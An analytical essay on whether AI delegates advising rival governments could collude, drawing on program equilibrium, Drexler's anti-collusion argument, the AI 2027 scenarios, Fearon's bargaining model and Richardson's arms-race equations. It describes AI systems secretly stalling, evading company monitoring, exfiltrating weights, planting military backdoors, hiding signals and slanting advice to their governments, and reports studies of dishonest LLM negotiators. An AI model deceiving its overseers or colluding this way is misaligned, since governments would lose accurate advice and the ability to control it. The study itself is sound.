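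An AI system might not be able to trust even its own successor. In a blog response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen gives only a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 could align its successor, Agent-5, to itself well enough in the month the scenario allows. He thinks Agent-4 might secretly stall instead. He calls his percentages intuitions, but his doubt seems reasonable, because if people find it hard to give an AI their goals, an AI may find it hard too.

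### Reading each other's code

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In his simplest example, a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and each player gets 4. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 2. Reading the code makes cooperation stable even in a game played only once, where a player would gain by breaking an ordinary promise to cooperate.

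Rival states are unlikely to deploy identical programs. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) credits Slepnev (2010) with a more flexible rule that doesn't require the programs to be identical: a program cooperates if and only if it can formally prove that the other program will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study such programs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Two of them will cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate.

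The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that the two programs cooperate. One can prove from their code that if a proof of this statement exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. (The real argument uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.) Such a program is also safe from exploitation, because it never cooperates without a proof that the other program will cooperate too.

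Critch and colleagues warn that the outcomes of these games are often counterintuitive, even for quite short programs. Some designs that one would expect to defect against each other cooperate, and vice versa. In practice, it has been hard to make any use of an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source, but the analysis proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may do better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they write programs that analyse the opponent's code and adapt to it. But those were short Python programs for simple games. A delegate built on a large neural network consists mostly of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet prove from those numbers what it would do in a crisis.

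Duclaux and colleagues therefore study partial transparency, where each program gets only some information about the other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation. They also prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, the stable outcomes (leaving aside programs chosen at random) are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both defect. Testing a system from outside doesn't rule out such a replacement, since a delegate could pass every test question and behave differently on everything else.

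If China steals the American delegate's weights, the Chinese delegate can read the American one, but the American one can't read the Chinese one. The Chinese delegate could then change its conduct without the American delegate seeing, and in a single round it would do best to talk whatever the American one did. The American delegate could work this out and would talk too. So each delegate has to be able to inspect the other and to know that the system it inspected is the one actually advising the other government, but states guard this kind of information.

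AI systems could also build up commitments in stages. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes systems that first bind themselves loosely, for example by handing their remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, and settle on exact terms once they know more. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni acknowledges that both are simplifications, and they are large ones for delegates working inside rival intelligence services. The ability to commit can also prevent a deal, as when one system locks in a demand for 50% of a resource and the other locks in a demand for 70%.

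### A successor built together

The two delegates could design a new system to replace them both, instead of inspecting each other. *AI 2027* describes such a deal and explains why it might work without trust. If one side breaks the deal when the new system is running on 30% of each country's AI infrastructure, that side has to fight 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its adversary's. Once the new system runs on most of a country's machines, it will also track down any hidden data centres there. Cheating becomes more dangerous as the replacement goes on, but at 2% or 3% it would still carry little risk, so something else would have to keep both sides to the deal at the start.

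This would be the kind of binding commitment needed when a decisive victory is possible, but the designers must know how to give a superintelligent system the goals they agreed on, which AI 2027 calls impossible today. Each side must also be able to check that the other is making the replacement. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, it takes nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only the joint system. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and intelligence agencies try to keep the undeclared part below 5%. Even at the end, the AIs are not entirely sure that the new system's goals include their secret bargain.

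Delegates also can't replace a country's chips unless its government agrees, presumably on their recommendation. A joint successor could therefore secure an understanding between delegates whose governments already trust them, but it wouldn't help delegates that haven't yet earned that trust.

### Whether many systems would collude

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, disputes that highly capable AI systems will inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates an argument from his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested superintelligence. He wrote in 2022 that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is hardest among many different systems with opposed tasks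 and limited communication, especially if one defector could ruin the scheme.

A secret can be much harder to keep when more systems share it. If every system has to keep the secret and each has a 95% chance of doing so for a year, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90% for two systems and 36% for twenty. This calculation assumes that the systems decide independently, which copies of one model would not do. This is why Drexler wants the systems to be diverse.

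The usual reply is that systems much smarter than their designers will find a way to reach an outcome they all prefer, and that people shouldn't expect to outwit them with clever incentives. Drexler answers that this assumption needs an argument. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him.

Rival states fall somewhere between Drexler's easy and hard cases. They might have just two important AI delegates that deal with each other for years and can see much of what the other's government does, which would make collusion easier. But the two states develop their systems separately, try to keep them from communicating, and hide their inner workings, which makes it harder. Some people who accept Drexler's argument as applied to large, carefully designed groups still expect two unconstrained superintelligent systems to collude.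 Drexler also has in mind a designer who chooses the systems, what they know and how they communicate. A government can do this for its own systems, but nobody can do it for the systems of two hostile governments.

### Unequal partners

Gatlen finds the agreement between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 in *AI 2027* implausible because Agent-5 is by then far more capable. DeepCent-2 could hardly tell whether Agent-5 was designing their joint successor honestly, and it might ask for more than Agent-5 was willing to give. Merging their values could also be hard, because a model's values are probably spread throughout its network. Gatlen thinks there is about a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to transplant its values with over 99% accuracy. The longer the work takes, the more likely human overseers are to become suspicious.

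Gatlen concedes, however, that the weaker AI could still do catastrophic harm. For example, it could get China to bomb American data centres or convince the world to shut both systems down. He imagines that open conflict would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. They could instead agree to delete one of them by lottery, with Agent-5 surviving 80% of the time and DeepCent's AI 20%, which would double each AI's chance of survival. He still questions who would make sure that the loser was really deleted.

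On his own numbers, inequality changes the terms of a deal but doesn't rule one out. If each AI values control in proportion to its share, any binding split that gives Agent-5 more than 40% and DeepCent's AI more than 10% is better for both than fighting. That leaves half of the total to bargain over. The weaker side can even get the larger share. In the scenario from AI Futures Project, Agent-4 and DeepCent's model would probably lose an all-out conflict, but together they get three quarters of space because the American AI is so reluctant to risk the destruction.

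A similar result holds in the repeated game. Suppose the stronger delegate could gain 12 by talking and the weaker one 7, with the other payoffs as before. The stronger one then needs a discount factor of at least 0.8, and the weaker one at least 0.6. If the weaker delegate gave the stronger one two thirds of a unit each period, perhaps by letting it win small disputes, both would need about 0.73.

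Gatlen's point about verification is harder to answer. A much stronger delegate might fool its partner about what it was building, and side payments wouldn't fix that. If the stronger delegate also expected to be able to win outright within a year, it would have little reason to care about retaliation after that.

### Making contact and agreeing on terms

Before two delegates can agree on anything, each has to find out that the other is willing. AI 2027 doesn't say how its two AIs got in touch. In the later scenario, the theft of Agent-4 makes contact possible. DeepCent tells its model to study the stolen weights, but the model gets around the company's monitoring and talks to a copy of Agent-4. The two then form what AI Futures Project compares to a corporate merger. Copies of both work throughout DeepCent so that neither can easily betray the other.

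Without a theft like that, making the first approach is risky. An honest delegate would report it, and the other party might be a team of human investigators. Suppose staying silent is worth 2 per period to a delegate, an understanding is worth 4 per period, and a failed approach gets the delegate shut down, which is worth 0. The approach is then worth making only if the other delegate is more than 50% likely to be willing, however patient the first delegate is. Delegates might hide signals in ordinary text or data that passes between the states, and this would be hard to rule out. But the other delegate would still have to look for the signal, understand it and decide not to report it.

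A tacit understanding avoids this risk because neither system has to approach the other. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems can learn to collude because it is profitable, even if their developers didn't intend it. This is more plausible for systems that set petrol prices, which change often and are visible to everyone. Delegates would face few crises to learn from, and much of what they did would be hidden in classified advice. If the Chinese delegate fails to expose an American exaggeration, the American delegate can't easily tell whether the Chinese delegate held back on purpose or didn't notice.

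Two delegates in contact could still fail to agree on terms. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates this with two people who want to go to a concert together, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both would rather hear their less preferred composer than go alone, but neither has a compelling reason to give way. AI systems developed separately might likewise have different ideas of a fair split, with one favouring equal shares and the other the largest total. They might also disagree about whether a threat is a bluff. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help, because any rule for settling the dispute would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule.

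People vary in this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research in which Western university students' average offers were usually 42–48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. A person used to one norm could easily make an offer that someone used to another norm would reject.

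The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about these failures because they could lead AI systems into a catastrophic conflict. For governments that fear collusion, the same failures offer some protection, because two delegates that can't agree on how to divide the gains may not collude at all. The Center wants developers to make their systems compatible, or to build a single joint system. Either might help prevent a war, but compatible systems would also collude more easily.

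## Effects on bargaining between states

Two delegates can affect a bargain between their states without negotiating it themselves. Each government decides what to accept by comparing a deal with what it would get from a war, and it relies on its delegate for that estimate. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle that wars keep happening even though they are costly. If both states would lose something by fighting, they should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than war would.

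### The settlement range

Suppose states A and B dispute a good worth 1 to each of them, such as a strip of land. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability $p$, and the war costs A an amount $c_A$ and B an amount $c_B$. A therefore expects $p - c_A$ from war and prefers any share $x$ above that. B expects $1 - p - c_B$ from war and would get $1 - x$ from a deal, so it prefers the deal if $x$ is below $p + c_B$. Both prefer the deal to war when

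$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

These values of $x$ make up the settlement range. If A wins with probability 0.6 and war destroys 0.10 of value for A and 0.15 for B, any share for A between 0.50 and 0.75 is better for both than fighting. The width of the range, 0.25, equals the total value the war would destroy.

The result needs only three mild assumptions: there is one true probability that A wins, neither leader has a strong taste for risk, and the good is divisible. The last assumption looks doubtful for a throne or a holy city, but states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, and Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible goods are really commitment problems.

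Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. The first is that each state knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has a motive to misrepresent them. The second is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. His model treats each state as a single actor, so it doesn't include a disloyal adviser, but such an adviser could make both problems worse.

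### What slanted advice does

Suppose A's delegate overstates A's chance of winning by 0.2. A now believes it would win with probability 0.8 and demands at least 0.70, up from 0.50. B, which has honest advice, would still concede up to 0.75, so a deal remains possible. If B's delegate also overstates its own side's chance by 0.2, B believes that A would win with probability only 0.4 and concedes at most 0.55, which is below A's minimum, so no deal satisfies both.

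| Advice | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Settlement range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| A's delegate adds 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Each delegate adds 0.1 for its own side | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Each delegate adds 0.2 for its own side | 0.70 | 0.55 | None |

If the delegates exaggerate by $e_A$ and $e_B$, A's minimum is $p + e_A - c_A$ and B's maximum is $p - e_B + c_B$. The range vanishes when the minimum reaches the maximum, which happens when

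$$e_A + e_B \ge c_A + c_B$$

So the range closes when the two exaggerations add up to at least the sum of the two costs. The true probability $p$ drops out, so it does not matter which state is stronger. In the example, the range stays open if only one delegate adds 0.2, but it closes when both do. Two delegates that wanted tension without war would therefore have a reason to coordinate, if only to keep their combined exaggeration below the combined costs of 0.25.

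Honest disagreement can have the same effect. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Fearon attributes much of the gap to Japan's better intelligence, which it couldn't share with Russia without giving away its military advantage.

When war would be very destructive, the delegates can't rule out a settlement just by exaggerating their governments' chances of winning. A's estimate of its own chances can't rise above 1 and B's estimate of A's chances can't fall below 0, so the two exaggerations can't add up to more than 1. If the two costs together exceed 1, as they surely would in a nuclear war over a minor island, both governments will still prefer some settlement to war. To prevent one, the delegates would have to mislead their governments about the costs too, for example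 by promising that a first strike would disarm the enemy.

The range can also vanish without war starting immediately. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance plays a large part in whether it starts. Still, in the last row of the table, whatever the current division is, at least one government thinks it would gain by fighting. A thinks so if it holds less than 0.70, and B thinks so if A holds more than 0.55.

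Exaggerating the rival's current strength has the opposite effect, making A willing to accept less. If A's delegate said that A would win with probability 0.4, A would settle for as little as 0.30. Warnings about the rival's future strength are more dangerous. Suppose the delegate truthfully puts A's chance at 0.6 today but predicts that it will fall to 0.2 by next year. Next year B would concede at most 0.35, whereas A expects 0.50 from fighting now. B can promise to leave A with 0.50, but A has no reason to believe that a stronger B would keep the promise. Unless B can hand over enough this year to make up the difference, A will expect to do better by attacking, even if the prediction is false. This is one of Fearon's commitment problems, and he regards it as the real cause of preventive wars between rational states.

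### Whether leaders can discount biased advice

Leaders know that advisers have interests. If A's leader knows that the delegate always adds 0.2, the leader can subtract 0.2 and bargain as if the advice were honest.

A delegate that expects this will change what it reports. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when both know how far their preferences differ. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. In a simple version of the model, the leader initially considers every chance of winning from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the delegate wants the leader to act as if the chance were 0.2 higher than it is. The delegate can then credibly convey only whether the chance is above or below 0.1. The leader acts on the average of the range, which is 0.05 after the bad message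 and 0.55 after the good one. When the true chance is exactly 0.1, the delegate wants the leader to believe 0.3, which is halfway between those averages, so it is indifferent between the messages. If the delegate's bias were 0.25 or more, it could convey nothing.

The leader in this model isn't fooled on average, so systematic flattery no longer eliminates the settlement range. But the leader has learned very little, which is also dangerous. In another part of Fearon's analysis, a state that doesn't know how much its rival would concede must choose between a modest demand and a larger one that might start a war, and it often does best to accept some risk.

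Discounting also requires the leader to know the bias, so flattery is most dangerous to governments that trust their systems. Suppose A's leader hears an estimate of 0.8 and thinks it equally likely that the delegate is honest and that it has added 0.2. The leader's best estimate is then 0.7. If B's leader reasons the same way, A demands at least 0.60, B concedes up to 0.65, and peace is still possible. The bargaining range disappears if both leaders are at least 62.5% confident that their delegates are honest when neither is.

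An AI delegate's bias might be particularly hard to learn, since wars are too rare to provide much of a track record and each new version may have a different bias. A biased adviser also has a motive to hide its bias. In Thordal-Le Quement's model in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage the decision maker from consulting anyone else. Even when decision makers know about a bias, they may not discount the advice enough. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, an expert recommended one of two options, and the decision maker could also refuse both. People who knew that the expert favoured one option discounted a recommendation for it only partially.

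*Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) finds that a decision maker who is worried enough about extreme bias can do better by consulting one expert than two.

B's behaviour is another clue. If B keeps refusing terms that A's delegate considers generous, A's leader might suspect that the delegate has overestimated A's strength. But B would also refuse if it were bluffing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. Similar warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A delegate that wanted its government to ignore such a warning could point out that Russia had good reason to exaggerate.

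### Settlements that serve the delegates

Delegates could also bring about peace on terms that suit themselves. In the honest example, A would accept anything above 0.50 and B anything above 0.25. The delegates could therefore take almost 0.25 for themselves, and both governments would still prefer the deal to war. They might take it as computing power, legal protections or control of the body that enforces the treaty.

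The delegates could take more by making their governments pessimistic. If each delegate understated its own side's chance of winning by 0.2, A would settle for 0.30 and B for 0.05, and the delegates could keep up to 0.65. Unlike the flattery that leads to war, this would look like success from outside, because the governments would have signed a treaty and the armies would be standing down. Neither leader would have much reason to ask whether better terms had been available.

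### A secret division behind a public treaty

AI Futures Project imagines such a settlement in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Agent-4 is at first the leading American system, but tests suggest it is misaligned, and the President orders its shutdown in October 2027. By then a stolen copy has formed its alliance with DeepCent's model, now called Deep-2. DeepCent also decides to freeze its copies of Agent-4, but before it can, Agent-4 sends its weights to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

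In November, Agent-4 leaks its weights across the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims the Americans shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance, and it offers to help these countries keep up. The United States threatens to isolate any government that uses Agent-4 and offers a share in 15% of American AI computing power to those that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and begin to use Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

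Agent-4 then creates problems that it offers to solve. It helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, while crime falls sharply in countries whose governments let it into their police work. It also works with Deep-2 to run tens of thousands of fake accounts that stir up hostility to the United States. Some governments threaten to bomb American data centres. As war starts to look almost certain, many countries put Agent-4 in charge of aiming their drone swarms and cruise missiles, and it secretly plants backdoors in other countries' military software. Deep-2 gains control of a substantial part of China's military technology. Neither system gets into any country's nuclear command.

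Agent-4 and Deep-2 would like to take over completely, but they put their chance at only 10%, and much of that depends on getting people to fight each other. On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI development could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3, which the United States now relies on, advises its government to make a deal, because the AIs behind the threats don't fear retaliation as human leaders do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't push the escalation far enough, and they contact Elara-3 directly.

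Agent-4 and Deep-2 offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. After some bargaining, Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to look after for the United States and its allies. A public arms control treaty conceals the deal. The joint successor that enforces the treaty will also enforce the division once humanity reaches space. Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which accepts. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments about the treaty but not the division. In later decades, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that their AI systems had betrayed them.

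So the negotiation is collusion against China, but for the United States it is an authorised, if painful, bargain. The American government helps keep it secret from everyone else. The lopsided terms fit Fearon's model, in which risk aversion like Elara-3's widens the range of deals a side will accept.

The story supports only part of the earlier argument that delegates do best when tension stays high and war never comes. Tension brings these AIs weapons and authority, but they first hope for a war that would cripple human defences, and settle because they doubt they can start one. Kokotajlo comments that the sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty feels a little too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have broken out. The scenario's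 main author says that the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed, and that he chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model.

### When collusion could prevent a war

Delegates that feared war more than their governments did might stop one. They could tell each other the secrets that their governments withhold, work out the actual settlement range, and advise both sides to accept a deal within it. In 1904, a trusted go-between might have told the Tsar that his army was weaker than he thought without revealing Japan's plans. Two delegates could do something similar if each could trust the other not to pass the information to its own side's generals.

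How likely the delegates are to keep the peace depends on what they would lose in a war. Suppose they negotiate with full authority and each values the disputed good as its state does. If each would lose 0.5 by fighting, both would accept any share for A above 0.10. If each would lose only 0.02, perhaps because they have copies stored safely elsewhere, both would accept only a share for A between 0.58 and 0.62, and a small misjudgement on either side could lead to war. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) reaches the related conclusion that human leaders' political bias affects the scope for peace because it changes how much a state can gain by threatening to fight.

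Whether the states benefit from this help also depends on how much the delegates keep for themselves. War in the example destroys 0.25 in total. If there was a 10% chance of war without the delegates' secret help, the expected loss was 0.025, so the states together come out ahead only if the delegates keep less than that. If war was nearly certain, the limit rises to almost 0.25. Collusion is therefore most defensible in an acute crisis, but delegates that could profit from rescuing their governments would have a reason to cause the crisis first, as Agent-4 does.

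Discovery of the collusion would create a further risk. Each government would learn that its estimates of the other had been unreliable for years, and that the system it would normally ask for a new estimate had misled it.

### How current models negotiate

AI systems are already capable negotiators in ordinary business settings. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used scenarios from a business school's negotiation course and found that GPT-5, now an older model, matched or outperformed students who had spent a semester on the subject. The most relevant work for states is *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The models bargained over a treaty in one kind of game, and in the others they divided up items or decided how to spend a shared budget. The experiments varied the models' general ability,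 how much they could reason, the number of players (up to ten) and how far the players' interests conflicted.

More capable models created more total value, but they also took more of it from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current models' abilities. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results. This suggests that two states with better delegates would miss fewer chances to settle, but the state with the weaker delegate could end up with little more than the least it would accept.

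It is less clear how well this applies to treaties. Zhang and colleagues report that outcomes varied less with differences in ability in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. But *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a Princeton senior thesis from April 2026, found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and negotiating diplomatic accords. Both findings could hold if stronger models take a large share in treaty games but that share grows little as the gap in ability widens. Either way, it is too early to assume that treaties protect the weaker side.

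Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested the honesty of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba by having them buy and sell groceries such as rice and soap, with 320 negotiations for each of five models. The buyer was always willing to pay more than the seller's minimum, so there was a range of prices that both preferred to no deal, as in Fearon's model. The models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time, but they were also rather dishonest. Another model rated them on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, with 2 as neutral, and agents that knew both sides' limits when the other agent didn't scored between 1.0 and 1.3.

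The dishonesty didn't help. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the uninformed buyer got 70% of the gains from trade and the informed seller got 29%. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side would get more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to the informed side making concessions towards the other's ambitious opening offer. A government that gave such a delegate excellent intelligence about a rival's limits might therefore get a worse deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, likewise found that models work out what the other side wants but don't reliably use that knowledge to bargain better.

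Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own profit and not for deception. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Trained sellers moved the price by up to 47%, and their honesty scores fell by up to 0.72. In one case the average price was higher than the most the buyer should have been willing to pay. When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, it made fewer deals, and the total gains fell by as much as 14% of what was available.

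A foreign ministry might well train its negotiating system in this way, and could then lose settlements that an untrained system would have reached. The lower honesty scores are harder to interpret, because a government may want its negotiator to bluff. The experiment didn't test whether the trained model also misled the party it was working for, which is what matters for collusion. It also used only one small model, which had no memory of earlier negotiations.

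Releasing a new model can change the outcome of a bargain even when nobody uses it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. They used data from about 80,000 simulated games between 13 models. In their setup, two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to act for them, and a regulator sets the rules. In one example, the regulator wants the fairest outcome, and the payoffs are 0.49 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob. Alice then releases a new model. Under the old rules she would use it and make the outcome less fair, so the regulator switches to rules under which neither party wants to use it. Alice's payoff rises to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46.

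Shapira and colleagues compared outcomes before and after more than 50,000 such releases. Many helped one party and hurt the other, and in some settings roughly three in ten of those were Poisoned Apples. Poisoned Apples became more common when the regulator could ban one model. In bargaining games with a regulator who wanted fairness, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, because each release could then change which model was banned as well as which rules applied. The rate fell again once the regulator could ban enough models.

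The mechanism resembles Fearon's, where the option of war determines which settlements are possible even if nobody fights. But Shapira and colleagues call their evidence controlled and don't claim that the effect has occurred in a real market. Rival states also have no regulator above them. The nearest equivalent would be an agreement between them on how their AI systems may negotiate, and a state could gain by revealing a new system just before the two sides settled the terms.

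## Effects on arms races

A government that overestimates its rival's current strength settles for less in bargaining and builds more weapons in an arms race. The rival then builds more in response, so a false report to one government increases the other's actual arsenal.

### Richardson's equations

The standard model of this process comes from Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered the calculation of weather forecasts. Let $x$ be the arms of country A and $y$ the arms of country B. In the simplest version, where the two countries are alike, their arms change at the rates

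$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = kx - ay + g$$

Each country adds arms in proportion to its rival's arms ($k$), cuts them in proportion to the burden of its existing arms ($a$), and adds a fixed amount out of grievance ($g$), even if the rival is unarmed.

Let $k$ be 0.6, and let $a$ and $g$ both be 1. With 2 units each, both countries are still building, because 1.2 − 2 + 1 is 0.2. With 3 units each, both are cutting back. They settle at 2.5 units each, where the three terms sum to zero.

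An arms race does not always settle. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) gives each country its own coefficients and describes the condition for a stable resting point as a contest between economic self-restraint and mutual fear. The product of the two $a$'s must be larger than the product of the two $k$'s. In the example, the products are 1 and 0.36, so the condition is met.

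### Adding an adviser that exaggerates

Richardson's governments know each other's arms exactly. Suppose instead that A knows only what its delegate reports, and that the delegate overstates B's arms by half. A then responds to $1.5y$, which raises its $k$ from 0.6 to 0.9. B still has honest advice. Arms stop changing when

$$x = 0.9y + 1, \qquad y = 0.6x + 1$$

which gives about 4.1 for A and 3.5 for B. If B's delegate also overstates by half, both countries end up with 10.

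| | A's arms | B's arms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both delegates honest | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Only A's delegate overstates by half | 4.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Both overstate by half | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Both overstate by two-thirds or more | No resting point | No resting point | |

One exaggerating delegate adds 2.6 to the total. Two might be expected to add 5.2, but they add 15.

The two delegates' exaggerations have a much larger effect together than separately because each country adds arms in response to the other's. When both delegates are honest and A adds one unit for some outside reason, B eventually adds 0.6 in response, and A then adds 0.36 in response to that. Each further increase by A is 0.36 times its previous one, so A ends up with about 1.6 extra units in all. If A's delegate exaggerates by half, this ratio rises to 0.54 and A ends up with 2.2 extra units. If both delegates do,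 it rises to 0.81 and A ends up with 5.3. If both exaggerate by two-thirds, each country fully matches every unit the other adds, so the responses never shrink.

A single delegate would have to report nearly 2.8 times B's real arms to start a runaway race alone. More generally, if the delegates exaggerate by $e_A$ and $e_B$, the race has no resting point when

$$(1+e_A)(1+e_B) \ge \left(\frac{a}{k}\right)^2$$

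In an arms race, the two delegates' exaggerations multiply, whereas exaggerations about the chance of victory added up to close the settlement range. Two delegates that wanted a lasting rivalry without a runaway race would again have reason to coordinate, and to do so carefully, because slightly more exaggeration can lead to far more arms. Each country's arms level off at 10 if both delegates overstate by 50%, but at 25 if both overstate by 60%. A race that will stop would be hard to tell at first from one that won't. Starting from 2.5, each country's arms at first grow by 0.75 per period if both delegates overstate by 50%, which leads to a race that stops, and by 1 per period if both overstate by two-thirds, which leads to one that never does.

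The equations also show how two delegates can make each other's warnings come true. Suppose both countries start at 2.5 and A's delegate reports that B has 3.75. If both delegates exaggerate, B really does have 3.75 less than two periods later. An auditor who compared the old report with the new inventory might decide that the delegate had simply been early. If only A's delegate exaggerates, B stops at 3.5 and the report never comes true. (A check against B's arms on the day of the report would catch the exaggeration in either case.)

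In this model, calling a rival more hostile does less damage than calling it stronger. Suppose each delegate raises its government's grievance $g$ by half but doesn't change the reported arms. Both countries' arms levels then settle at 3.75. The combined effect is exactly the sum of the effects each delegate would have alone, and arms levels still settle however much grievance is added. In practice the two kinds of warning probably go together, since a government that thinks its rival is hostile is also likely to respond more strongly to each new missile.

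### What the equations leave out

In Richardson's model, maintenance costs slow a country's buildup through $a$, but nothing stops it from spending more than it has. If each country could afford only 6 units, two delegates that both overstated by half would push them only to 6. That is still well over twice the level that honest delegates would produce, and the money might come from schools or hospitals.

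The model also leaves out deterrence. A government that is sure it could destroy an attacker after absorbing a first strike may not care whether the attacker has 1,000 missiles or 2,000, so its $k$ should fall as its own arsenal becomes secure. A delegate that wanted the race to continue would then have to argue that the arsenal was not secure, for example because the rival could soon find the government's submarines.

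The model's most important omission is probably inspection, which would directly reduce the exaggeration. If inspectors or satellites removed half of each delegate's exaggeration, leaving 25%, both countries would settle at 4 instead of 10. Satellite photographs similarly reduced the exaggerated American estimates of Soviet missile numbers behind the "missile gap".

Real governments also take time to respond. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay for intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and factory construction. They find that if the delay is too long, the resting point becomes unstable and arms swing up and down by growing amounts, even when both countries want peace. They also find that an earlier analysis by Hill set the limit on the delay three times too high. By their formula, the limit in the example is 0.98 periods with honest advice and 0.83 if both delegates overstate by half.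 This would imply that quick advice from AI steadies a race. However, the equations don't include false alarms or surprise attacks, which are behind the usual worry that AI will make crises move too fast for people.

In other models, the question is whether a build-up crosses a dangerous threshold. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes this of 1984 work by Intriligator and Brito. Richardson's own equations can also produce a threshold if the countries begin with goodwill, so that $g$ is negative. Suppose $g$ is −1 and both delegates report double the rival's actual arms, which raises $k$ to 1.2. The threshold is then 5 units each, so two countries with 4 units each would disarm completely, while two with 6 units each would arm without limit. With honest advice there would be no threshold, and both pairs would disarm. Two countries with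 dishonest delegates could therefore stay calm for years until a temporary scare pushed their arms above the threshold and started a race that continued after the scare had passed.

### A race in AI itself

The delegates have a more direct stake in an AI race, because the states are building, among other things, more computing power and better versions of the delegates. Such a race may also be closer to having no resting point. A missile costs money to maintain and earns nothing, whereas AI can generate income that covers part of its upkeep, which would lower $a$. If $a$ were 0.8 instead of 1, both countries would settle at 5 with honest advice, and exaggerations of one-third on each side would be enough to remove the resting point. If $a$ were below 0.6, there would be no resting point even with honest advice. Shortages of chips and electricity would still limit the race.

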